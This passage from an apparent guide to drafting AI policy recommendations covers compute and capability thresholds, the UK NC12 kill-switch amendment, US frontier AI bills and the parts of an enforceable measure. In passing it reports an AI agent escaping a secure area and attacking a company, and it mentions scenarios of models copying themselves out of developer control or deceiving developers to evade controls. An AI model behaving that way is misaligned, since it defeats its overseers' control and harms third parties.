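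*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes counting run-time compute as well, but it is hard to decide which run-time compute to count. A total over all users mostly measures the model's popularity. By the formulas above, that total would exceed training compute once the model had processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, even if people used it only for harmless tasks such as finding recipes. Compute per answer is closer to the concern, but the developer can't know it before training, and regulators would have to monitor how people use the model.

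*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours another fix, a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, whose developers carry out such training runs once or twice a year. The investor David Sacks made a related complaint in October 2026 about a draft bill written by Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that its 10^25 threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups.

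Raising the threshold spares those start-ups, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall because training a model with that ability takes less computing power every year. The threshold should rise with the size of the largest new models if the concern is their unknown abilities. People who disagree about whether 10^25 is outdated often have different purposes in mind, so a recommendation should state what its threshold is for.

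Lawmakers can at least make the threshold easier to change. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, despite urging from experts and governments, and the July text of Article 51 kept the threshold at 10^25. California will reassess its definitions every year from 2027. Because officials may not use their power to revise a threshold, a recommendation could include a date by which they must either change it or publish their reasons for keeping it.

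### Tested capability

Capability is closer to what people worry about than compute is, and AI companies already base some of their own rules on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls on release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

Some capability definitions compare a model with its rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of tests. This definition never needs a new number as models improve. But a model stops being covered once it falls more than a year behind, even though its abilities haven't changed. That is acceptable for a rule about new and unfamiliar abilities, but a poor fit for a rule about a particular danger. The vetting proposal avoids this problem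 because a model that has taken over Zero Energy stays covered however good its successors become.

Testing needs people with the right skills and access to the model. In July, when the EU's powers were about to take effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the unit doesn't grow and Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, there will be three to nine models per staff member by the end of 2028.

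Even a well-staffed unit would find general-purpose models hard to test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares them with task-specific systems, such as a program that only predicts whether a borrower will repay. An evaluator can test that program on the kind of applications it will receive in practice and check its predictions against known repayments. A general-purpose model has no single task to check and no natural limit on what users may ask. Its results also vary with the prompt and with any fine-tuning. Zero Energy avoids part of this problem by testing one narrow ability with a clear outcome.

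Test results also come too late to determine whether a developer needs a training licence, because the developer must know this before there is anything to test. This is a large part of why proposals for such licences rely on compute instead. The delay does not matter for a rule about who may receive a finished model.

### Use, and rules written for other kinds of AI

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and other AI systems by the risks they pose, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The risk from these other systems depends heavily on their use, so a program that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than one that sorts holiday photos. After this year's amendments, the rules for listed high-risk uses apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028.

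Wang and colleagues think lawmakers should normally define the AI they regulate by its use and consequences. One general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and assess tenants, and these uses raise different legal problems. They share little except technical properties such as the model's size and compute, which are a poor guide to any one of the harms. A compute threshold can therefore be both too broad and too narrow. It may catch a large climate model and miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation.

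They also describe how a technical definition can backfire. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with similar commercial traits that fell outside the definition. A developer might similarly stay just below a compute threshold and add ability through distillation or longer reasoning.

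Rules written for task-specific AI can fail when lawmakers apply them to general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues give the example of a New Mexico bill that covered both generative and predictive AI systems. It required disclosure of who owned the datasets and what "factors in the data" were behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a credit score, such as income and past defaults, but the developer of a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens has no such list for a paragraph of text. Anyone borrowing a clause from an older AI law should check what kind of system it was written for.

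Defining systems by use has limits too, especially for the severe risks that many AI risk communicators care about. Someone who plans to use a model in an attack will not register that as a high-risk use, and a model could be stolen before its developer has sold it to anyone. The EU rules on general-purpose models can reach further because, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains, they may apply to models that a company never releases.

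Wang and colleagues accept technical definitions as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules based on use or consequences must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the technical rule must outweigh its harms. They name catastrophic risks as a case where waiting for harm may be too dangerous, which puts them closer to the defenders of compute thresholds than their general advice suggests. For the vetting proposal, the first condition is the hardest to meet. Hacking is already a crime whatever tools the hacker uses, so a supporter would have to explain why prosecuting hackers afterwards isn't enough. One possible reason is that many hackers work from abroad.

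### Developers and named models

Definitions based on a developer's revenue or spending are easy to administer, because companies already keep accounts. They also limit the burden on small firms, which answers part of Sacks's objection. But revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A new company with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model and stay below a revenue threshold. A threshold based on training spending would cover that company, but the same sum buys more compute as chips improve, so the threshold would become outdated much as a compute threshold does. A law also needs to count affiliated companies together, as California's does, or a large firm could avoid the threshold by training its models through a small subsidiary.

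Naming a model is the simplest method. It suits a request about one event, such as asking a minister to require a report on a particular release. It works badly as the basis of a lasting rule because the developer can release a new version under another name, and if people can download the model, there may soon be thousands of modified copies with their own names. Naming one company's product may also look like a campaign against that company. The EU's power of designation is a compromise, since officials can add an individual model such as ESM3 to a general class but must justify the decision against published criteria.

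### Combining definitions

Ansari regards compute thresholds as a useful first screen that can't do the whole job. A proposal can use compute to decide which models someone must test, and the test result to decide which models need stronger controls. This would repair a weakness in the vetting proposal, which let a developer escape by keeping its model away from the AI Security Institute. An amended version of its scope might read:

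> A developer must submit a general-purpose model to the AI Security Institute for testing before release if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The institute may also require developers to submit a smaller model if published test results suggest similar ability. The vetting rules apply to any model that, with its cyber safeguards off, takes over Zero Energy or an equally secure network.

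The 10^26 threshold limits the institute's workload, and the power to call in smaller models covers some of those that fall below it because of distillation or better algorithms. An outsider could check the amendment's first sentence against a developer's disclosures, if the law required them. "Similar ability" is harder to check, and a developer would probably contest it. The amendment is also more demanding than the original. Companies that would have accepted vetting for two OpenAI models may oppose compulsory testing of their own, and ministers would have to find the institute the staff to do it.

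## Naming who must act and what power they hold

As amended, the vetting proposal would require developers to submit their largest models to the AI Security Institute for testing and to vet anyone who receives a covered model with relaxed safeguards. Neither the institute nor a sympathetic MP has the authority to impose these duties. Parliament would have to pass a law, and some public body would have to enforce it. If a recommendation only describes what developers "must" do, an official reading it has to work out who could make them do it, and may conclude it's someone else's job.

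### What each office can do alone

Policymakers differ in what they can do without anyone else's agreement. The times in this table are rough estimates for the UK and the US.

| Office | Can do alone | How soon | Needs others in order to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbench legislator | Question ministers, propose an amendment, back a public statement | Days to weeks | Pass the amendment |
| Committee chair | Press ministers in public; in the US Congress, usually decide which bills get a hearing | Weeks to months | Publish a committee report, change the law |
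| Minister | Use powers that are already in law | Days to weeks | Gain new powers, which often takes a year or more |
| Regulator | Issue guidance, demand information, investigate and penalise within its remit | Weeks for guidance, months or years for a penalty | Extend its remit |
| Procurement or budget official | Make safety tests a condition of a purchase or grant | The next tender or budget round | Reach developers who don't want the money |
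| US state legislator | Introduce a state bill | The next session | Pass the bill, which may take effect a year or more later |
| Diplomat | Raise a subject with another government, suggest wording for a joint text | Days to weeks | Commit their own government; a treaty takes years |

The chair of a House of Commons committee can gather evidence that other backbenchers would struggle to get, but still has only one vote. In June 2026 MPs debated the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates UK rules for protecting essential services from cyberattack. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the technology committee, proposed three new clauses and cited a report by her committee. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), she had also spent seven years asking in written questions how far the government depended on Amazon and Microsoft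 for cloud computing, and had learned that it kept no central record. She did not force a vote on her clauses, and the minister promised to work with her.

Onwurah also told MPs that the tax authority and the NHS are tied into multi-year cloud agreements. An official with a similar agreement for AI services might have to wait years to add a safety test unless the supplier agreed to it earlier. But a purchasing condition usually needs no new law, and a developer who wants the contract has a reason to accept it.

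The person holding an office can change before a recommendation takes effect. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* that by the end of July the UK had a new prime minister, who had appointed an AI minister to attend cabinet. New ministers need not keep their predecessors' promises, so it is safer to address the recommendation to the office and then put the request to whoever holds it.

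### Who adopts, who carries out and who complies

Most measures need a legislature or minister to adopt them, an agency to carry them out and a company to comply. The cyber security bill gives these roles to different bodies. Once Parliament has passed it, a minister can direct a regulated organisation to deal with a threat to national security. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 45* (2026) explains that the minister can delegate compliance monitoring to a regulator. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026) covers the minister's power to give directions to the regulators themselves.

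The amended vetting proposal gives the AI Security Institute the job of testing models, but it names nobody to check whether developers really vet their users. The institute is an obvious candidate for that job too, though it would need new powers. In August, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a clause that would let it set standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them and require a company to suspend one that failed. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains the text. With a narrower power of the same kind, the vetting proposal could read:

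> By 30 June 2027, the Secretary of State responsible for AI should introduce a bill that requires developers to vet everyone who receives a version of a covered model with relaxed safeguards. The bill should empower the AI Security Institute to inspect developers' vetting records and to suspend access to a model if the checks are inadequate.

If the policy failed, an outsider could now tell whether the minister hadn't introduced a bill, the institute hadn't inspected anything or a developer had ignored the rules. But the new wording also gives people more to oppose. Developers currently let the institute test their models voluntarily, and they might share less with a body that could penalise them. Ministers might prefer an established regulator. A communicator with no strong view on which agency should act can leave that choice to the minister and ask for a decision by a given date.

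### Amendment NC12

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative backbencher, proposed adding a clause, NC12, to the cyber security bill to create what supporters call an AI kill switch. Sobel drafted it with input from the campaign group ControlAI, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* and to lgonza, who belongs to an organisation that some ControlAI staff founded. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

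The text appears in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that it ran, in an emergency. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network;
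- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously; and
- the result was a catastrophic risk.

A risk counted as catastrophic if it was reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services or critical infrastructure, severe, large-scale harm to human life, or a significant weakening of national security, defence or intelligence.

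Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament a report explaining why and try to arrange a debate in each House. A separate report every six months would have had to cover the possible causes of AI emergencies, including hostile uses of AI, autonomous cyberattacks and the development of systems that could escape human oversight, such as "superintelligent AI".

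NC12 names its actors clearly. Parliament would adopt the clause, the Secretary of State would give the shutdown order and the data centre's operator would comply. The operator would also have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. But the clause said only that regulations "may" confer the shutdown power, so even if Parliament had passed it, a reluctant minister could have kept the power from taking effect by never writing the regulations. The six-monthly report was one of the firmer parts of the clause because it did not depend on regulations.

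The text was also narrower than its supporters said. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel says that the switch would cover the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres, and that ministers could use it if they had sufficient evidence that things would go wrong. But the clause required a network to have been compromised already. It also applied only to AI systems available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so it would not normally have covered a company's unreleased model, however dangerous. Superintelligence appeared only in the list of subjects for the six-monthly report.

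MPs reached the clause on 16 June, 90 days after Sobel proposed it. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that he chose not to push it to a vote and asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, to consider adding it to the bill. Narayan replied that the bill already let the Secretary of State direct a regulated organisation when an actual or threatened compromise of its network endangered national security. Such a direction could require the organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Narayan then agreed to meet Sobel.

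The minister's answer was partly right. The power in the bill is wider than NC12 in one respect, because a threat is enough to trigger it. But as Narayan described it, the power protects organisations whose own networks are at risk. Suppose a model running in a London data centre attacked a hospital. The minister could tell the hospital to disconnect, but might not be able to shut down the data centre if the data centre's own network was sound. Anyone who asks for a new power will probably be told that an existing one is enough, so it helps to have a case like this ready.

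A vote would probably have failed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that MPs did vote on that day. All three lost, the closest by 84 votes, and the bill then passed its final Commons stage without NC12. By not forcing a vote, Sobel avoided a recorded defeat and got a meeting, which is about as much as a backbencher can get from a majority government with its own plans.

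The clause also had less support than ControlAI's general position. By early May, according to lgonza's figures, roughly 45 MPs had signed the group's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Only 12, including Sobel, signed NC12. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ControlAI asked for signatures in scores of individual meetings and may not have sought sponsors for the clause as widely.

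In August, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. It extended the duties from data centres to AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison. It also covered harm from any AI system operating from a data centre, whether or not the public could use it. These changes closed some gaps in NC12, but the new version still required a network to have been compromised.

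Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported on the peers' call for emergency powers on 7 September. The government had rejected it by 11 September. *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a BBC story reposted on Slashdot, gives the reason that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if developers built the same thing abroad. This objection is stronger than Narayan's because it concerns what any British minister can achieve alone. It applies less to an attack run from a British data centre, because cutting the power there could stop the attack.

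The government then sought different powers for itself. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, appears to describe the same clause, and objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. NC12 may have helped lead to the amendment, but ministers had other reasons to act, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the start-up Hugging Face.

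### An existing power in Washington

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice.

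The new framework dealt directly with frontier models but was not binding. Export-control officials already had a binding power they could use without waiting for Congress, but few recommendations about the release of frontier models had been addressed to them. Most of the American proposals described in earlier sections were addressed to Congress, where a bill can wait for years. In July, members of Congress introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, weeks after the Commerce Department had taken two models out of use without new legislation.

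A communicator who needs a quick result should therefore look for existing powers before proposing new ones. Export controls, purchasing rules and emergency laws may apply to AI even if their drafters never considered it. Sobel cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which gives British ministers wide powers in extreme emergencies, as a precedent for NC12.

Applying an existing power to AI can have unwelcome effects. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and British MPs quickly noticed the effect. On 16 June, Melanie Ward MP told the Commons that the US government had decided that nobody outside the US should have access to the models. Onwurah used the same episode to warn against relying on American technology. An older law may also lack checks that a new one would include, such as NC12's requirement to report to Parliament within seven days. A recommendation to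 use an existing power can include a request that the official publish the reasons for each use and a date for reviewing it.

### Measures that need several actors

It isn't always clear which actor is best placed to reduce a given risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this uncertainty as a difficulty for policymakers. After the Zero Energy result, for instance, a developer could restrict access to its model, a software company could fix weaknesses and a hospital could disconnect equipment. Each could reasonably think one of the others should act first.

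Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. No single actor has authority over developers, cloud providers and critical infrastructure at once. Preparation also benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so each actor is tempted to leave it to others. Mengesha cites experiments with games about climate change, in which players who preferred to cooperate still stopped investing in a shared defence when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay.

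The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. It could restrict access to the filings.

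Suppose a minister ordered a data centre to shut down because an AI model there was attacking the power grid, and at the same moment warned a hospital that kept its records in the building. The operator might plan to cut the power within ten minutes, while the hospital might need an hour to move to a backup. Comparing the two plans beforehand would reveal the 50-minute gap. NC12 required data centres, but not their customers, to hold emergency exercises.

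Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Badly chosen triggers could also erode trust through false alarms or let harm build up through missed warnings. The authority could encourage good plans by offering access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Nobody has tested the registry, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety and public health.

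The proposal names the organisations that would file plans but not the authority that would receive them or the official who would set up that authority. Mengesha calls the proposal tentative, so the omission is reasonable. A communicator who took it to a minister would have to fill the gap, perhaps by suggesting that the minister start smaller and invite one developer, one cloud provider and one hospital trust to file plans for a single scenario by a fixed date. That would need no new law, and Mengesha thinks openness about plans may improve coordination substantially even without a legal commitment.

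## Naming the measure

The vetting proposal now has a minister to introduce the bill, an institute to inspect the records and developers to do the vetting. But "vet" could mean anything from asking for an email address to interviewing a customer's employer. The draft also lets the institute suspend access when checks are "inadequate" but doesn't define an adequate check. A complete measure has seven parts: a verb, a trigger, a standard, a deadline, money and staff, a consequence for failure, and a record of what people did. A short recommendation can leave some of these out, but its writer should know which parts are missing and who will fill them in.

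### The seven parts

A loose version of the duty might read:

> Developers should ensure appropriate vetting of people who use models with relaxed safeguards.

"Ensure" describes a result without naming any act. "Check each user's identity and security work" names two acts, and an inspector can verify whether the developer performed them. Some duties need several verbs. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill on frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would make large developers "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they only had to write and publish the framework, they could then ignore it. The bill's duty to revise is weaker, since developers would have to review the framework every year but update it only if they think that appropriate.

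The trigger determines when the duty begins. Without one, a developer could hand over the model in March and not check the user until December, so the vetting rule needs the words "before giving anyone access". In the FRONTIER Act's July text, the main trigger is the size of the company. A frontier developer must publish a framework once it has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company that had spent $5 billion but earned only $40 million would not meet this trigger, which is the usual weakness of revenue thresholds.

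The standard is what someone has to achieve. For vetting, it could be written proof that the owner of any system the user plans to attack has agreed to the test. Standards for whole models are much harder to write. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside bodies licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the largest developers reduce risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass with anticipated benefits of $30 billion and fail with $15 billion, though it is equally dangerous in both cases. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster would treat the two cases alike, but it might also block a model with enormous benefits. Both tests depend on estimates that nobody can make precisely, and developers have a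 reason to be optimistic about benefits.

A deadline lets outsiders see when something is late. The July text gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, and gives developers a year to publish their frameworks. That leaves developers about six months to adapt if the requirements arrive on time, and if they don't, developers must still publish a framework that meets the requirements in the act itself. This fallback is worth copying because agencies do run late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

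Money and staff are easy to forget because they seldom appear in the sentence that people quote. One framework for federal oversight would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, to test them before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Commenting on the framework, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up. If there were 20 releases a year and each took four people six weeks, testing would take 480 person-weeks, or between ten and eleven full-time staff. But if five developers submitted models at the same time, CAISI would need 20 people.

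Anyone recommending tests before release should state whether developers must wait for a license or may proceed if the regulator hasn't acted by a deadline. If the regulator is short of staff, a licensing system will delay even harmless models, while a deadline will let even dangerous ones out.

The consequence gives people a reason to comply and can also affect how honestly they report. Under the July text, an outside assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. It could keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. An assessor would therefore be safer reporting problems in writing, which would help offset the temptation to please the companies it assesses.

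The July text requires the Under Secretary to review the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and to publish the decision and the reasons even when nothing changes. People outside the agency can use this record to check what happened. But the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds. Better algorithms could make a dangerous ability possible with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary would have to record that fact but could not lower the compute threshold in response.

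With all seven parts, the duty could read:

> From 1 January 2028, before giving a user a version of a covered model with relaxed safeguards, a developer must confirm the user's identity and obtain written consent from the owner of any system the user plans to test. The developer must keep these documents for two years. Every six months, the AI Security Institute must inspect the documents for 100 users chosen at random and publish the results. If documents are missing for more than five of these users, the institute must bar the developer from adding users until it has corrected its checks. The government should fund eight inspectors for this work.

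The numbers are illustrative, but a drafter would need some way to choose them. Suppose the limit on failures is 5 per cent and a developer skipped the checks for one user in ten. Inspectors who sampled 100 users at random would catch the developer about 94 per cent of the time, but with a sample of 20 they would do so only about 61 per cent of the time. The larger sample takes more work, so a minister who cut the number of inspectors would also weaken the standard.

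Critics can also question far more in the new version. A security firm might object that it often has to investigate criminals' servers, whose owners will never consent. That problem was hidden in the loose version, and someone would have run into it later, perhaps during an attack.

### Real texts compared

In April 2023, three weeks after an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the US non-profit that had organised it published Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The brief made seven recommendations:

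1. Require "robust" audits by outsiders, along with certification.
2. Control who can use large amounts of computing power.
3. Set up "capable" national agencies for AI.
4. Make someone legally liable when AI causes harm.
5. Guard against leaks of AI models and trace any that occur.
6. Increase funding for technical research on AI safety.
7. Write standards for recognising and handling what AI systems generate or recommend.

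In the brief, each of these is a heading with a longer explanation. On their own, the headings name an area for action but usually leave the details open. A government could satisfy the sixth by adding one dollar to a research budget. The third is easier to check because an agency either exists or doesn't, though people could still argue about "capable". For officials who had barely thought about AI policy in 2023, a list of seven areas was probably more useful than one fully drafted clause.

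Several of the same ideas appear in more detail in the 2026 bills. The FRONTIER Act includes outside audits, a new federal office, and security requirements for model weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a model. The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, deals with liability. This does not show that the brief influenced the bills, since many other groups were asking for similar things.

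Vague measures are still common in international texts. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

| Text | Act | Trigger | Standard | Deadline | Consequence |
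|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Policymaking in the Pause*, first heading | Mandate audits and certification | Open | "Robust" | Open | Open |
| Paris Call | Allow outside testing | "Where appropriate" | No common limits on risk | None | Public criticism |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Hire an independent auditor | Becoming a large frontier developer | The developer's own published framework | One year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later; then every year | Federal enforcement |
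| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators test models | Before internal or external deployment | Safety standards set by government | 18 months for most measures | Blocked release, civil penalties |

"Where appropriate" weakens the trigger column most. A company that never invites a tester can say that testing wasn't appropriate, and nobody can prove otherwise. The phrase may also be why OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could all sign. A critic who wanted to improve the text without losing them could ask each signatory to publish its own definition of "appropriate" by a fixed date.

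The two American audits apply different standards. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, within minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets. A developer that promises little could therefore pass easily. The separate assessment of whether the risk is low enough applies only to companies with revenues above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months. The SAFE draft would apply a government standard and require testing even for models that the company planned to use only in-house.

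Senator Adam Schiff introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on outside verification bodies. All three bills, none of which was law in early December, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

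Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three, but they see its timetable as its biggest problem. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. But a shorter timetable would require the government to hire evaluators and write standards faster than it usually does.

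### Principles, provisions and legal text

A communicator can offer a measure as a principle, a list of provisions or draft legal text. A principle suits an office that hasn't yet chosen a direction. It takes little legal knowledge to write and leaves a sponsor room to bargain, but someone else will make nearly all the choices that decide whether the measure works. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) describes a framework built on six principles, which Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published in October 2026.

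The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a list of provisions before the bill text. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), dated 19 November, describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice and constructive feedback on the text. According to a release on Targeted News Service, they released the discussion draft on 2 December, so anyone who wanted to change the outline before the text came out had 13 days. A list is often the best form for an outside expert, because readers can debate who should test a model without also debating legal wording, and members of Congress have professional drafters who can turn the result into legislation.

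Legal text makes sense when a sponsor has asked for it or a bill is already open to amendment, but it is the hardest form to get right. The FRONTIER Act's July text numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later clauses refer to them by letter, as in "subsection (l)" for the definition of a frontier model. A reader can work out that l, the twelfth letter, means the twelfth definition. A court probably would too, but an opponent's lawyer could exploit the mistake, and people with less practice at drafting will make worse ones.

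Draft text also exposes its writer's choices to anyone who obtains a copy. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. The investor David Sacks objected to the draft's compute threshold, fearing that it would reach too many companies. Within days Anthropic said that it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A statement in favour of "sensible federal standards" would have drawn neither complaint, but lawmakers would have learned much less from it about what Anthropic was prepared to accept.

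### Borrowed bill language

Legislators seldom write bills from scratch, especially when they have little help. In *Who Passes Business's 'Model Bills'?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied bills that the American Legislative Exchange Council, a pro-business group, writes for state lawmakers to introduce. He found that lawmakers were more likely to rely on these bills when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, particularly if they already sympathised with business. A ready-made bill saves such a lawmaker weeks of work, but it can also contain choices that the lawmaker doesn't have the staff to examine.

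Some state lawmakers working on AI share and adapt bill language, and compare what lobbyists have told them, in a private group on the messaging app Signal called "Frontier AI Legislators". Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, started the group. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* reported in March 2026 that it had nine members from seven states, all Democrats. Monique Priestley, a member from Vermont, said that often only one or two people in a state legislature are trying to lead on AI, against some of the largest companies in the world.

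The group has also influenced what its members leave out of their bills. While working on New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, Bores and a co-sponsor came to think its section on outside audits had been weakened. Other members worried that lobbyists would cite the weakened section in other states as the most that any state should require. Partly for that reason, Bores and the co-sponsor removed it and saved it for another bill.

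Small changes to borrowed text can change what a bill covers. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's definitions with those in the California and New York laws. The states count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, and the June draft left that condition out. Suppose a model helped 60 criminals kill one person each. No single incident would have more than 50 casualties, so the state wording would exclude these deaths, but the June wording might not. The July bill restored the condition. It also counted a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a reportable incident, as the state laws do and the June draft did not.

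Anyone offering a model bill should mark the phrases that depend on local law and explain what each definition is meant to cover. A busy office can then adapt the wording without accidentally changing the bill's effect.

### Essential and tradable provisions

A sponsor will probably have to give something up to pass a bill, and may give up the wrong thing if nobody has explained which provisions matter most. In the September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories name three provisions as the minimum: binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories say whistleblower protections and safety rules for children's chatbots also deserve attention, but leave both out of the minimum.

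This lets readers compare each bill with the letter, which makes the letter more useful than its loose wording suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November that would let states keep stronger laws and that covers risks from AI systems that improve themselves. But the revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards, so it falls short of the minimum, which the SAFE draft appears to meet.

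A coalition's minimum demands may be lower than those of its members, because twenty organisations can agree on a short list of essentials more easily than on a long one. In July, ARI, which led the letter, published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, which criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. By September, the coalition had listed this concern among other important measures rather than its essentials.

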